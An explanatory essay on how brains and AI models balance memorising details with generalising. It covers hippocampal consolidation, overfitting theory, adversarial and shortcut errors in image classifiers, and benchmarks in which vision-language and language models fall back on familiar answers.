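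*Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons* describes direct evidence for pattern completion in CA3 as scarce and unclear. It also notes that earlier recordings from the dentate gyrus included cells other than those that send its output, so researchers may have misjudged what CA3 receives.

Experiments that interfere with CA3 avoid this difficulty. *Memory, modelling and Marr* describes mice whose CA3 cells lacked a receptor they need for changing their connections. The mice had trouble finding a hidden platform only when the experimenters had removed most of the usual landmarks.

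There is also evidence of separation in people. The brain's response to a picture normally weakens when the picture is repeated. *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* describes a study in which a similar but not identical picture, such as a different apple, produced a renewed response in the area comprising the dentate gyrus and CA3. Neighbouring areas did not show this effect.

On the standard view of consolidation, the hippocampus reactivates its memories until the neocortex has completely taken them over. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that complete transfer would often make generalisation worse, because experiences contain coincidences as well as reliable patterns. In their model, a "teacher" network represents the environment and produces examples, which can be more or less noisy. A "notebook"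 network, representing the hippocampus, stores these examples, and a "student" network, representing the neocortex, learns from replays of them.

A simplified case with one connection shows why the amount of replay matters. Suppose the connection's ideal strength is w, but the stored examples suggest w plus a random error with variance σ². If replay moves the connection from zero by a share k of the way to the suggested value, its expected squared error is

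(1 − k)² w² + k² σ²

The first term comes from the part of the real pattern that the student hasn't learned, and the second comes from the noise it has learned. Their sum is smallest when k = w² / (w² + σ²). The table sets σ² to 1.

| w² (signal relative to noise) | Best k | Error with no replay | Error at best k | Error with full replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
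| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 1.00 |

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 100 inputs and 100 memories. When the teacher was perfectly predictable, more replay always improved generalisation. With some noise, replay improved generalisation at first and then worsened it, and with a lot of noise any replay could worsen it. They propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalisation. The hippocampus keeps the original memory.

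In one example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds fly and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. It should not learn that strawberries match her father's shirt, although her hippocampus may keep that detail as part of her memory of the day.

The theory implies that damage to the hippocampus should erase memories of such coincidences, however old, but spare older memories of reliable patterns. Studies of amnesia have found both results. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure how predictable the experiences in those studies were, so the match between the theory and the findings depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The brain would also need some way to judge predictability before it knew which patterns would last.

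The division of labour may also be less strict than these theories suggest. Taylor and colleagues describe evidence that the hippocampus can itself generalise, by linking a new event to an older one it brings to mind. This is quick, but people may later confuse what they inferred with what they experienced. Alternatively, the hippocampus could keep the memories separate and combine them only when a question requires it, which avoids guessing in advance which ones will be relevant. Taylor and colleagues concluded that both explanations are probably right.

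### When old learning helps and when it interferes

People often learn similar things in quick succession, before slow consolidation can do much to separate them. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested the effects on 305 people. They first learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The angle from the summer position to the winter position was the same for every plant, for example 120° clockwise. Participants then learned the positions of six new plants, for which the angle was the same as before, 30° different or 180° different. Finally they returned to the first six, without feedback on the winter positions, so that the researchers could see which angle they used.

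People began the second task more accurately when its angle was the same as the first task's or similar to it. But when they returned to the first plants, people whose angle had changed by 30° were about 20 percentage points more likely to use the new angle than people whose angle had changed by 180°.

Small neural networks given the same sequences of trials behaved more extremely. After a 30° change they applied the new angle to all the old plants, and after a 180° change they applied it to none of them. The networks represented similar tasks in the same two dimensions, so learning the second task altered the first. They represented opposite tasks in separate dimensions. This took longer to learn but left the first task intact.

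Averaging the results for people hid two different strategies. Of the 80 people in the 30° group who had learned the second angle, 38 used it when they returned to the first plants, and 42 went back to the original angle. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in accuracy at the start of the second task | 0.06 | 0.21 |
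| Accuracy for a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy for summer positions, which they had to memorise | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Correct recall of which half of the study a plant first appeared in | 76% | 90% |

Lumpers were better at extending the rule and splitters were better at remembering particular plants, so effort alone does not explain the difference. Changing the size of the random initial weights reproduced this difference in neural networks. Networks with small initial weights formed compact, shared representations and behaved like lumpers, while those with large ones kept the tasks more distinct and behaved like splitters.

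Participants who used the new angle on the old plants had not necessarily forgotten the old angle. Nobody told them that the task had changed, so they could reasonably have concluded that the winter positions of all the plants had shifted by 30°. Lumpers' poorer memory for when each plant appeared suggests that they had merged the two sets. But Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, and a single session of about 35 minutes can't show whether people are lumpers or splitters in general.

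Similarity had a different effect in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 54 participants predicted whether seeds would grow, using the amounts of sun and water for one type of seed and its position on a map for the other. Half the participants had the same underlying pattern in both tasks, and the other half had different patterns. The researchers expected the shared pattern to help, but during training the group that had it was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. In a later test the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance, and both groups did about equally well on new cases.

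Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggest why. In the group with the shared pattern, corresponding cases in the two tasks produced similar brain activity at first. By the test, the activity was dissimilar, as it was in the other group.

Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training explains why their result differs from Holton's. Holton's participants finished one task before starting the next, so they had a rule ready to transfer. Menghi's participants practised both tasks mixed together and had to keep them apart before they had learned either. To test this, researchers would have to compare both schedules on the same tasks.

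Menghi and colleagues also trained their neural networks on both tasks mixed together. The effect of a shared pattern on learning speed depended on how similar the two tasks' inputs were. When the inputs were entirely separate, the shared pattern had no effect. When they partly overlapped, it slowed learning, as it had in people. When they were identical, it made learning much faster, because the network could treat the two tasks as one.

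## Does remembering details make a model generalise worse?

The student network in Sun and colleagues' model generalised worse when it replayed noisy memories for too long. Statisticians long expected any model able to memorise its data to predict new cases badly. Work on neural networks has since shown that the outcome depends on how the model stores the details. Details compete with the general pattern when capacity is limited, but much less when the model has ample room for both.

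### Bias and variance

Suppose a learner wants to estimate the curve f(x) = x² at x = 0, where the true value is 0. It has measurements at 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on, each with random noise of variance 0.04, and it averages the k measurements nearest to 0. Its error has two parts:

expected squared error = (average estimate − true value)² + variance of the estimate

The first part is the square of the bias, the error that would remain after averaging estimates from many data sets. The variance measures how much the estimate changes between data sets, and here it equals 0.04/k.

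| k | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0080 | 0.0084 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0057 | 0.0073 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0136 |
| 21 | 0.37 | 0.1344 | 0.0019 | 0.1363 |

With k = 1, the learner reproduces every measurement exactly, including its noise. Averaging seven measurements removes most of the noise and adds little bias, while averaging 21 adds more bias because it includes points where the curve is much higher. Without noise, k = 1 would give no error, so remembering each measurement hurts here only because the measurements are noisy. Statisticians call it overfitting when a model matches the noise in its data so closely that its predictions suffer.

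Classical theory guaranteed good generalisation only for models that could not fit arbitrary labels. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) sums up this older view as "generalization begins where memorization ends".

### Networks that could memorise anything

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that successful image-recognition networks could learn completely random labels for their training pictures. There was no pattern to find, so the networks must have memorised the pictures one by one. Yet networks of the same design generalised well when they learned from the real labels, which showed that the capacity to memorise doesn't by itself prevent generalisation. As Andrew Lampinen points out in his essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, this result did not contradict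 the classical guarantees, because they don't establish whether a model that can memorise everything will generalise.

Researchers then found a pattern called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new cases falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts. It peaks when the model has just enough capacity to fit all its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Dubova and Sloman (2023), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, give an example with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line missed the bends. A polynomial of degree 20 passed through every point but swung wildly between them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 also passed through every point but stayed close to the true curve elsewhere. Fitting noise without much harm to predictions is called benign overfitting.

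### How memorising noise can be harmless

A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner has tasted 20 berries. Red berries have an average sweetness of 1 and green ones of −1, and each measurement has noise of variance 0.04. The learner codes colour as 1 or −1. It also records 1,000 irrelevant details of each berry, such as specks and scratches, as small random numbers whose squares add up to about 1. It predicts sweetness as a weighted sum of all these features.

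With 1,001 weights and only 20 berries, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Suppose the learner uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is where ordinary gradual training leads in a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero. Its weight on colour is then approximately

Σ (colour × sweetness) / (20 + 1)

where the 20 comes from the berries' colours and the 1 is the combined strength of the details. This averages 0.95, close to the true value of 1. For each berry, colour leaves part of the sweetness unexplained, and the learner stores that remainder in the weights on the details.

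When the same berry comes back, its details match the stored pattern fully and the prediction is exactly right, including the noise. A new berry's details match each stored pattern with a strength of only about 0.03, positive or negative, so the 20 stored remainders have little effect and partly cancel. They add about 0.0008 to the expected squared error, for a total of about 0.005. A learner that recorded only colour would have an error of 0.002, so memorising does not help here, but it does very little harm.

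Remembering details would make generalisation much worse if each detail were as prominent as colour. The combined strength of the details would be about 1,000 instead of 1, and the weight on colour would fall to about 20/1,020, or 0.02. The learner would remember all 20 berries perfectly but predict almost nothing about new ones.

The number of details matters too. To isolate its effect, suppose colour plays no part and there is only noise to fit. If there are n berries and D details of equal strength, drawn from a bell curve, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of

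0.04 × D / (n − D − 1) when D is less than n − 1

0.04 × n / (D − n − 1) when D is greater than n + 1

| Irrelevant details | Fits all 20 berries exactly? | Error from fitting noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | No | 0.014 |
| 10 | No | 0.044 |
| 18 | No | 0.72 |
| 22 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 40 | Yes | 0.042 |
| 100 | Yes | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.0008 |

With about 20 details, the learner can only just fit the noise, and only by using very large weights, which cause large errors on new berries. With 1,000, it can spread the noise over many small weights. The formula for bias and variance still holds, but people had wrongly assumed that variance keeps rising with capacity.

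More data can increase the error. With 40 details, going from 20 berries to 38 raises it from 0.042 to 1.52, because the learner again has barely enough details to fit every berry. Dubova and Sloman note this effect, and also that overfitting can be catastrophic rather than benign. A penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation, would flatten the peak in error.

Benign overfitting also does not fully explain large language models, because they do not memorise all of their training text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that they do copy training text word for word, but extremely rarely compared with the rest of their behaviour.

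### Rules and exceptions

Many details are worth remembering, unlike noise. Someone learning English needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". Farné and colleagues therefore studied a task in which a model has to learn a rule and memorise individual examples. Most training examples follow a simple rule that sorts them into two classes. The rest, a share ε, are "facts" with random labels. The researchers measured how well a model recalled the facts and how well it applied the rule to new examples.

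A linear model with one weight for each input could not do both well, whatever the penalty on its weights. Kernel methods have more capacity. They predict a label from a new item's similarity to every stored example, and in this task two parts of the similarity measure matter. Its linear part, with strength μ₁², picks up the rule, and its nonlinear part, with strength μ⋆², can store facts. When training minimises squared error, the penalty that gives the best generalisation is

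λ = μ₁² [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − μ⋆²

or practically zero if this is negative. With 10 per cent facts, the number in square brackets is 0.94. A nonlinear part 0.94 times as strong as the linear part therefore makes any further penalty unnecessary. The model then recalls every fact and still generalises as well as this method can. Its error on new cases was 20.8 per cent in one example, compared with 20.1 per cent for an ideal learner of the rule.

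Like the berries' details, the nonlinear part stores the exceptions and, much as a penalty would, slightly weakens the rule. If the nonlinear part is too weak, the model needs a penalty that erases some facts to generalise as well as it can, but if it is too strong, the model recalls the facts and learns the rule less well.

Some conflict remains with the hinge loss, another common training objective, which penalises only answers that are wrong or insufficiently clear. No kernel that recalled every fact also reached the lowest possible error on new cases, though the difference was small. With a fixed share of facts, kernel methods also learn the rule slowly. Four times as much data eventually halves their error, but cuts an ideal learner's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues proved this slower rate for squared error and found numerical evidence for it with the hinge loss. Researchers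 don't yet know whether any neural network can match the ideal rate and also remember the facts.

Another experiment used photographs, with correct labels for cats and dogs and random labels for cars. Kernel methods showed a similar trade-off, but deeper networks that learned their own representations largely avoided it. The theory does not yet explain how training produces such representations.

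Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked inside networks that had learned both a rule and many wrong answers. The rule was addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained small networks on half of all possible sums, with up to 80 per cent of the answers changed to wrong ones. The networks trained on the most wrong answers did badly on new sums, as if they had never learned the rule.

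But the network had also learned the rule. In a network that has learned this kind of addition, each unit's weights rise and fall in a regular wave. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect, even when 80 per cent of the training answers were wrong. The discarded part contained most of the memorised errors. Memorisation and generalisation therefore had competing effects on the network's output.

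This rescue depended on knowing what the rule looked like. A more general method, which tried to separate units that generalised from units that memorised, helped much less because most units did some of both. A common explanation of why networks generalise, given in Lampinen's essay, is that they tend to learn shared patterns first because many examples push the weights in the same direction, while each exception is supported by only one example. Liu and Lu's experiment complicates this explanation, because their networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones at the very start of training.

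Tasks differ in how much they require memory or generalisation. A model has to remember the capital of France, for example, because it can't work it out from a general rule. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that language models rely on memory most for factual questions, and more so as they get larger, while they generalise more in translation and reasoning.

### Why rare cases may need memorising

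Memorising can also improve accuracy on new cases. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman argued that this happens when the world contains many rare kinds of thing. A learner that sees an odd example only once cannot tell whether it is a mistake or the first of a rare kind. Remembering a mistake usually does little harm, because few later cases will resemble it, but a learner that ignores a rare kind will get its later members wrong.

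Suppose 100 rare kinds of bird each make up one in 1,000 of the birds a learner will meet, and it trains on 1,000 labelled photographs. About 37 of these kinds will appear exactly once. If the learner ignores those 37 photographs as outliers, it may misclassify every later bird of those kinds, which make up about 3.7 per cent of the birds it will meet. Storing the photographs could avoid those errors, provided that birds of the same kind look alike.

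The benefit of remembering depends on how rare the kinds are. If the same tenth of all birds came from 100,000 kinds, each making up one in a million birds, about 100 of those kinds would appear once in training. Remembering them would help with only 0.01 per cent of later birds. Feldman's argument therefore shows that the best accuracy can require memorising, but not that every detail is worth keeping.

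Storing an exception separately can also protect the general pattern. Lampinen's essay gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that adjusted its general idea of birds to fit penguins might get worse at recognising other birds. A stored exception can still cause errors on very similar cases, even if the model's average accuracy hardly changes.

### When memory and generalisation do compete

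For some models, reproducing a training example is an error. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, are supposed to produce new examples like those in their training data. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) describes research in which such models first learned the general distribution of the data and only later began to memorise examples. When memorisation began depended on the size of the model and of the data set. One test compares each generated example with its closest match in the training data. If the generated example is no closer to that match than training examples usually are to one another, the model is probably generalising. Stopping training before memorisation begins avoids the problem, but it would not help a model that needed to store facts.

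Generalisation and memory also conflict when representations share parts. Recommendation systems predict what a user will choose next, and some newer ones describe each product with a short sequence of codes, some of which it may share with other products. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) finds that such a system can predict a sequence of products it has never seen because it remembers which codes tend to follow one another, so apparent generalisation between products is often memory for their codes. But sharing codes also weakens the system's memory for particular sequences of products, the same drawback of overlap that Frankland and colleagues described for human memory.

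### Do people have capacity to spare?

Psychologists have often assumed that people must simplify their experiences to generalise. Dubova and Sloman (2026) propose in a longer article, also called *Excess Capacity Learning*, that people may sometimes do the opposite. They call capacity constrained when it is too small to keep every detail of past experience, sufficient when it is just enough, and excess when it is more than enough. The berry learner has constrained capacity with 10 details, roughly sufficient capacity with 20 and excess capacity with 1,000.

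Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) illustrates how remembering details might help, using the example of someone who eats a bad burger. A learner with limited capacity might remember only that it usually likes burgers. One with excess capacity would also remember the restaurant and the day of the week, which could matter if a different chef works that day. Remembering the day helps only if there is such a link, and after one meal the day could just as well be a coincidence.

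Dubova and Sloman (2023) cite evidence that people remember individual examples and general patterns at the same time. People respond faster and more accurately to items they have seen before. They also classify an unseen average member of a new category better than other unseen members. These findings are consistent with excess capacity, but they fit complementary learning systems just as well, since separate systems could store the examples and the pattern.

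*One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) shows that separate systems are not strictly necessary for learning both individual episodes and rules. Artificial networks with excess capacity learned both and retained them as they went on to learn more. The result does not show how the brain does this.

There is also evidence against the proposal. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues, in *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people were very poor at learning even small sets of random patterns, whereas image-recognition networks can learn very large sets. People might still have plenty of capacity for meaningful experiences, but Dubova and Sloman's theory would need a way to measure that capacity independently of how well people generalise.

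Even when people keep the details, they may not combine them into one representation. Shtulman (2026), in *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, gives the example of the sun, which seems to circle the earth although people learn at school that the earth circles the sun. People are slower and less accurate at judging "the earth orbits the sun" than "the moon orbits the earth", which is true on either view. The everyday observations apparently support a competing belief instead of making the scientific one more robust.

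### Remembering what did not matter at the time

In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something that doesn't help with the present task but may help with a later one. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks usually fail at it when they rely only on their weights, and that stored episodes can help.

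One of their tests used 4,096 made-up codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into other symbols. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the training exercises. The trained network could recite the definition, and it could translate those symbols when the definition was in its input. Otherwise, its accuracy on them was close to zero.

A second test used 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The network trained on 20,000 statements in one direction and all but 200 of their reverses. Its accuracy on the missing 200 was also close to zero, although it could reverse a statement that was in its input.

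The researchers then trained and tested networks that received earlier documents along with each question. At least one document was relevant, and the others were usually unrelated. These networks generalised very well on both tests. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training the original network on more examples at a time, so the benefit came from having relevant information alongside the question.

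The networks also had to learn to use what they retrieved. Some training documents in the second test contained both a statement and its reverse, so the network could practise reversing within a single document. Without such documents, accuracy on the missing reverses was only about 12 per cent. The corresponding figure for the codebooks was about 6 per cent.

Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. In simulated mazes, the network practised finding 15 of 20 objects and then had to find the other five, which it had often passed. Retrieving stored episodes helped it substantially, but it still did much worse on them than on the practised objects. In a test built from facts about categories, the network without retrieval could often guess a missing fact from what similar things had in common, so retrieval added less.

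Lampinen and colleagues argue that retrieving episodes helps because training shapes a network's weights to suit the training questions, so the weights may not store a fact in a form that suits a different question. An episode keeps the original information, and the network can use it to work out the answer when the new question arrives. A developer could instead work out such implications in advance and add them to the training data, but would have to guess which ones will matter. Retrieval postpones that choice, but the researchers made retrieval easy by selecting a relevant document themselves. A system working alone would have to search all its memories and recognise that an old episode is relevant to the new question, even though it wasn't stored for that purpose.

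## When do AI models miss differences that matter?

An old case helps with a new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. AI models sometimes apply what they have learned to a case that differs in one decisive detail, and sometimes change their answer when nothing important has changed. Researchers first studied both errors closely in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories.

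### Too sensitive and too invariant

An image classifier misses a difference that matters when the object changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. This error is called excessive invariance. The opposite error, excessive sensitivity, is changing the answer when the object is still the same. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could cause this second error by altering an image so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

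Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed how extreme this invariance can be in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that loses no information, so it can be run backwards from its output to the image. It turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. A thousand of them are scores for the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to make a new picture. If the scores came from a dog and the ignored numbers from a bus, for example, the picture would look like a bus, but the network would assign it exactly the same probabilities as the dog.

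This network classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, roughly as well as standard networks of the time. ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards, showed the same weakness when the researchers searched for pictures with matching scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for using all the evidence for it. Once a few features are enough to label the training pictures, this objective does little to make the network use others. Their remedy adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make this impossible, so that evidence about the label has to go into the scores.

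A common defence against adversarial examples trains a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a chosen distance of a training image. The distance is usually a simple measure of how much the pixels have changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that this defence can make excessive invariance worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why.

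Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, whereas shifting the whole 3 slightly to one side may change many more pixels but leaves it a 3. If a defence trains the classifier to ignore only changes of fewer than 20 pixels, the classifier may still misread the shifted 3, so it remains too sensitive. If the defence also covers changes of 20 pixels or more, it trains the classifier to call the 5 a 3, which makes the classifier too invariant.

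The conflict arises because the number of pixels that differ between two images doesn't match how different they look to people. A measure of distance that always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would remove the conflict. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits, since anyone who had one could classify an image by its nearest labelled example.

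They tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. In one version, no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One researcher also altered digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered.

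At least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. Everyone agreed on the digit in 98 out of 100 unaltered images.

The researchers then checked whether classifiers agreed with people about the images whose digit had changed. An undefended network agreed on 51 per cent of the program's images, but five defended ones agreed on only 8 to 27 per cent. When the program changed a few pixels by any amount, the undefended network agreed on 80 per cent and the defended ones on 27 to 58 per cent. Some of these images went beyond the changes a particular defence was meant to withstand, so a fairer comparison used networks that differed only in the size of the changes they had trained against. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

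One defence came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87 per cent or more if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested the defence on the program's 100 images. It kept the original label for 96 per cent of them but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy as matching the original label, even when the changed image shows another digit.

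Also shifting and rotating the training images made the defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network. All these tests used MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, but the argument applies to any task where the measure of distance doesn't match people's perception.

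### Shortcuts

A classifier that is too invariant can still score well on ordinary test images if they contain a clue that happens to go with the right answer. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8, though it is probably a poor one in everyday handwriting. Relying on a clue that works in the training data but not more widely is called shortcut learning.

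Tramèr and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which training for robustness favours a shortcut. Every item belongs to one of two classes. A reliable clue, which defines the class, is +½ for one class and −½ for the other. An unreliable clue is always +1 or −1, and it matches the class with probability

½ (1 + 1/k)

where k is large in the wider world but close to 1 in a tidied data set. If k is 100 in the world and 1.1 in the data set, the unreliable clue matches the class 50.5 per cent of the time in the world and 95.5 per cent of the time in the data set.

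A change of more than ½ can reverse the reliable clue, and with it the true class, but no change smaller than 1 can reverse the unreliable clue. Training a classifier to ignore changes of up to 0.99 therefore pushes it towards relying on the unreliable clue. The classifier will be right 95.5 per cent of the time on test items from the same data set, with or without those changes, but barely better than chance on any other data.

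In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured how much image classifiers rely on texture as a shortcut, using pictures of objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. The network ResNet-50 chose it only 22 per cent of the time. Training the network on pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture a poor guide to the object, raised this to 81 per cent. The network could learn to use shape, but ordinary training pictures rarely required it.

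Networks still struggle to recognise shape. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study from September 2026 in which Biyu He's group at New York University tested more than 200 networks on distorted images. All of them did worse than people at recognising objects from overall shape alone. People can reliably recognise a cat even from a rough silhouette (ntv, *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten*, 2026). Silhouettes are unlike most of the photographs that networks train on, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity rather than a preference for texture.

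### Five-legged dogs

Vision-language models can also make mistakes because they have learned so much about ordinary objects that they can often answer a question about a picture without relying on it. This helps when a sofa hides part of a dog, but misleads them when the dog is unusual.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had answered perfectly on a set of unaltered pictures, but on the altered ones they were right 2.1 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of their answers gave the usual number of legs. People who saw the pictures for only two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

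The models did almost as badly with other familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a flag with a star missing. They averaged 17 per cent across seven kinds of task. GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, reached 31 per cent overall but only 5 per cent on questions about legs.

In one task, the number of shapes followed a regular pattern in every cell of a grid except one. The researchers had just invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised them. Even so, accuracy was only 22 per cent, and more than half of the wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The models can therefore pick up a misleading expectation from the picture as well as from training.

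Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to find out whether the visual evidence was missing or unused. A simple classifier trained on the output of the model's vision component could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95 per cent of the time, so that output did contain the difference. But the difference had almost no effect on the complete model's answers. It answered "four" to nearly everything and was therefore right half the time.

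Some reliance on prior knowledge is reasonable, as a Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose the visual evidence is 19 times as likely for a five-legged dog as for a four-legged one, but only one picture in 10,000 shows a five-legged dog. The probability of five legs is then about 0.2 per cent, so "four" is the better answer. If half the pictures show five-legged dogs, the same evidence makes the probability 95 per cent. A model that reasoned this way would change many of its answers if told that the pictures might be altered.

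In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models chose from four possible counts. For comparison, 25 people looked at each picture for a few seconds. The researchers used the majority's answer, which makes people look somewhat more accurate than a typical individual.

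| | Correct on normal pictures (%) | Correct on altered pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, by majority | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |

The models gave the usual count for 39 per cent of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11 per cent, so most of the errors were not miscounts. The models had more trouble with removed parts than with added ones. For instance, they were much more likely to give the usual number when a four-legged animal was missing a leg than when an animal had extra tails.

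Warning models that some images had been altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised their accuracy on altered images by just 4.3 percentage points. This was far less than the calculated gain for models that had clear visual evidence and used it properly. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made the animal harder to recognise and raised accuracy by the same amount. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

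Newer models seem to be better at this. They averaged 49.5 per cent, well above the 17 per cent of 2025, and still averaged 46.8 per cent when they had to supply the number themselves instead of choosing from a list. But the later test used different pictures, and many of its alterations were more obvious than a single extra leg, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the main test and left out the strongest models of late 2026.

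Making a model locate each part seems to help more than warning it. Molmo-72B can point at objects. On Vo and colleagues' altered animals, it was right 90 per cent of the time when it pointed to the legs, and 49 per cent of the time overall. It often answered without pointing, presumably because there was no sign in the question that the animal was unusual.

### Riddles without the trick

Language models can also miss a small change to a familiar riddle. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, but many models still bring up the horse.

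Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 adults, who answered three of each kind. The table includes the two models that had memorised the originals best.

| | Correct on originals (%) | Correct on altered versions (%) |
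| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. People tended to make the opposite mistake and took genuine riddles literally. The scores on the original riddles are hard to compare, because the researchers left out people's answers to riddles they already knew, whereas the models had probably been trained on many of the riddles and their solutions. The altered riddles are a fairer comparison, since neither people nor models are likely to have seen them.

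To measure what the models remembered, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, Gemini was right more than twice as often as Claude on the altered ones. A model can therefore remember a riddle and still avoid giving the old answer, provided it checks whether the details still match.

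The researchers argue that a model should work out whether each question needs a trick, even if nearly every text that reads like a riddle has one. They consider the defence that the other models were making a sensible inference in expecting a trick, and that a reader might even suspect the person asking had misremembered the riddle. The human results support the researchers' view, because people looked for a trick in 63 per cent of the originals but only 12 per cent of the altered versions.

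None of the nine models used extended reasoning in this experiment, so the scores probably understate what they can do. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 earlier models were also nearly perfect on familiar puzzles and much worse on altered ones. Prompting them to think in a structured way reliably improved their answers but didn't close the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that by 2026 at least one model had largely overcome the problem on these riddles, even without extended reasoning.

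### Refusing the harmless and accepting the harmful

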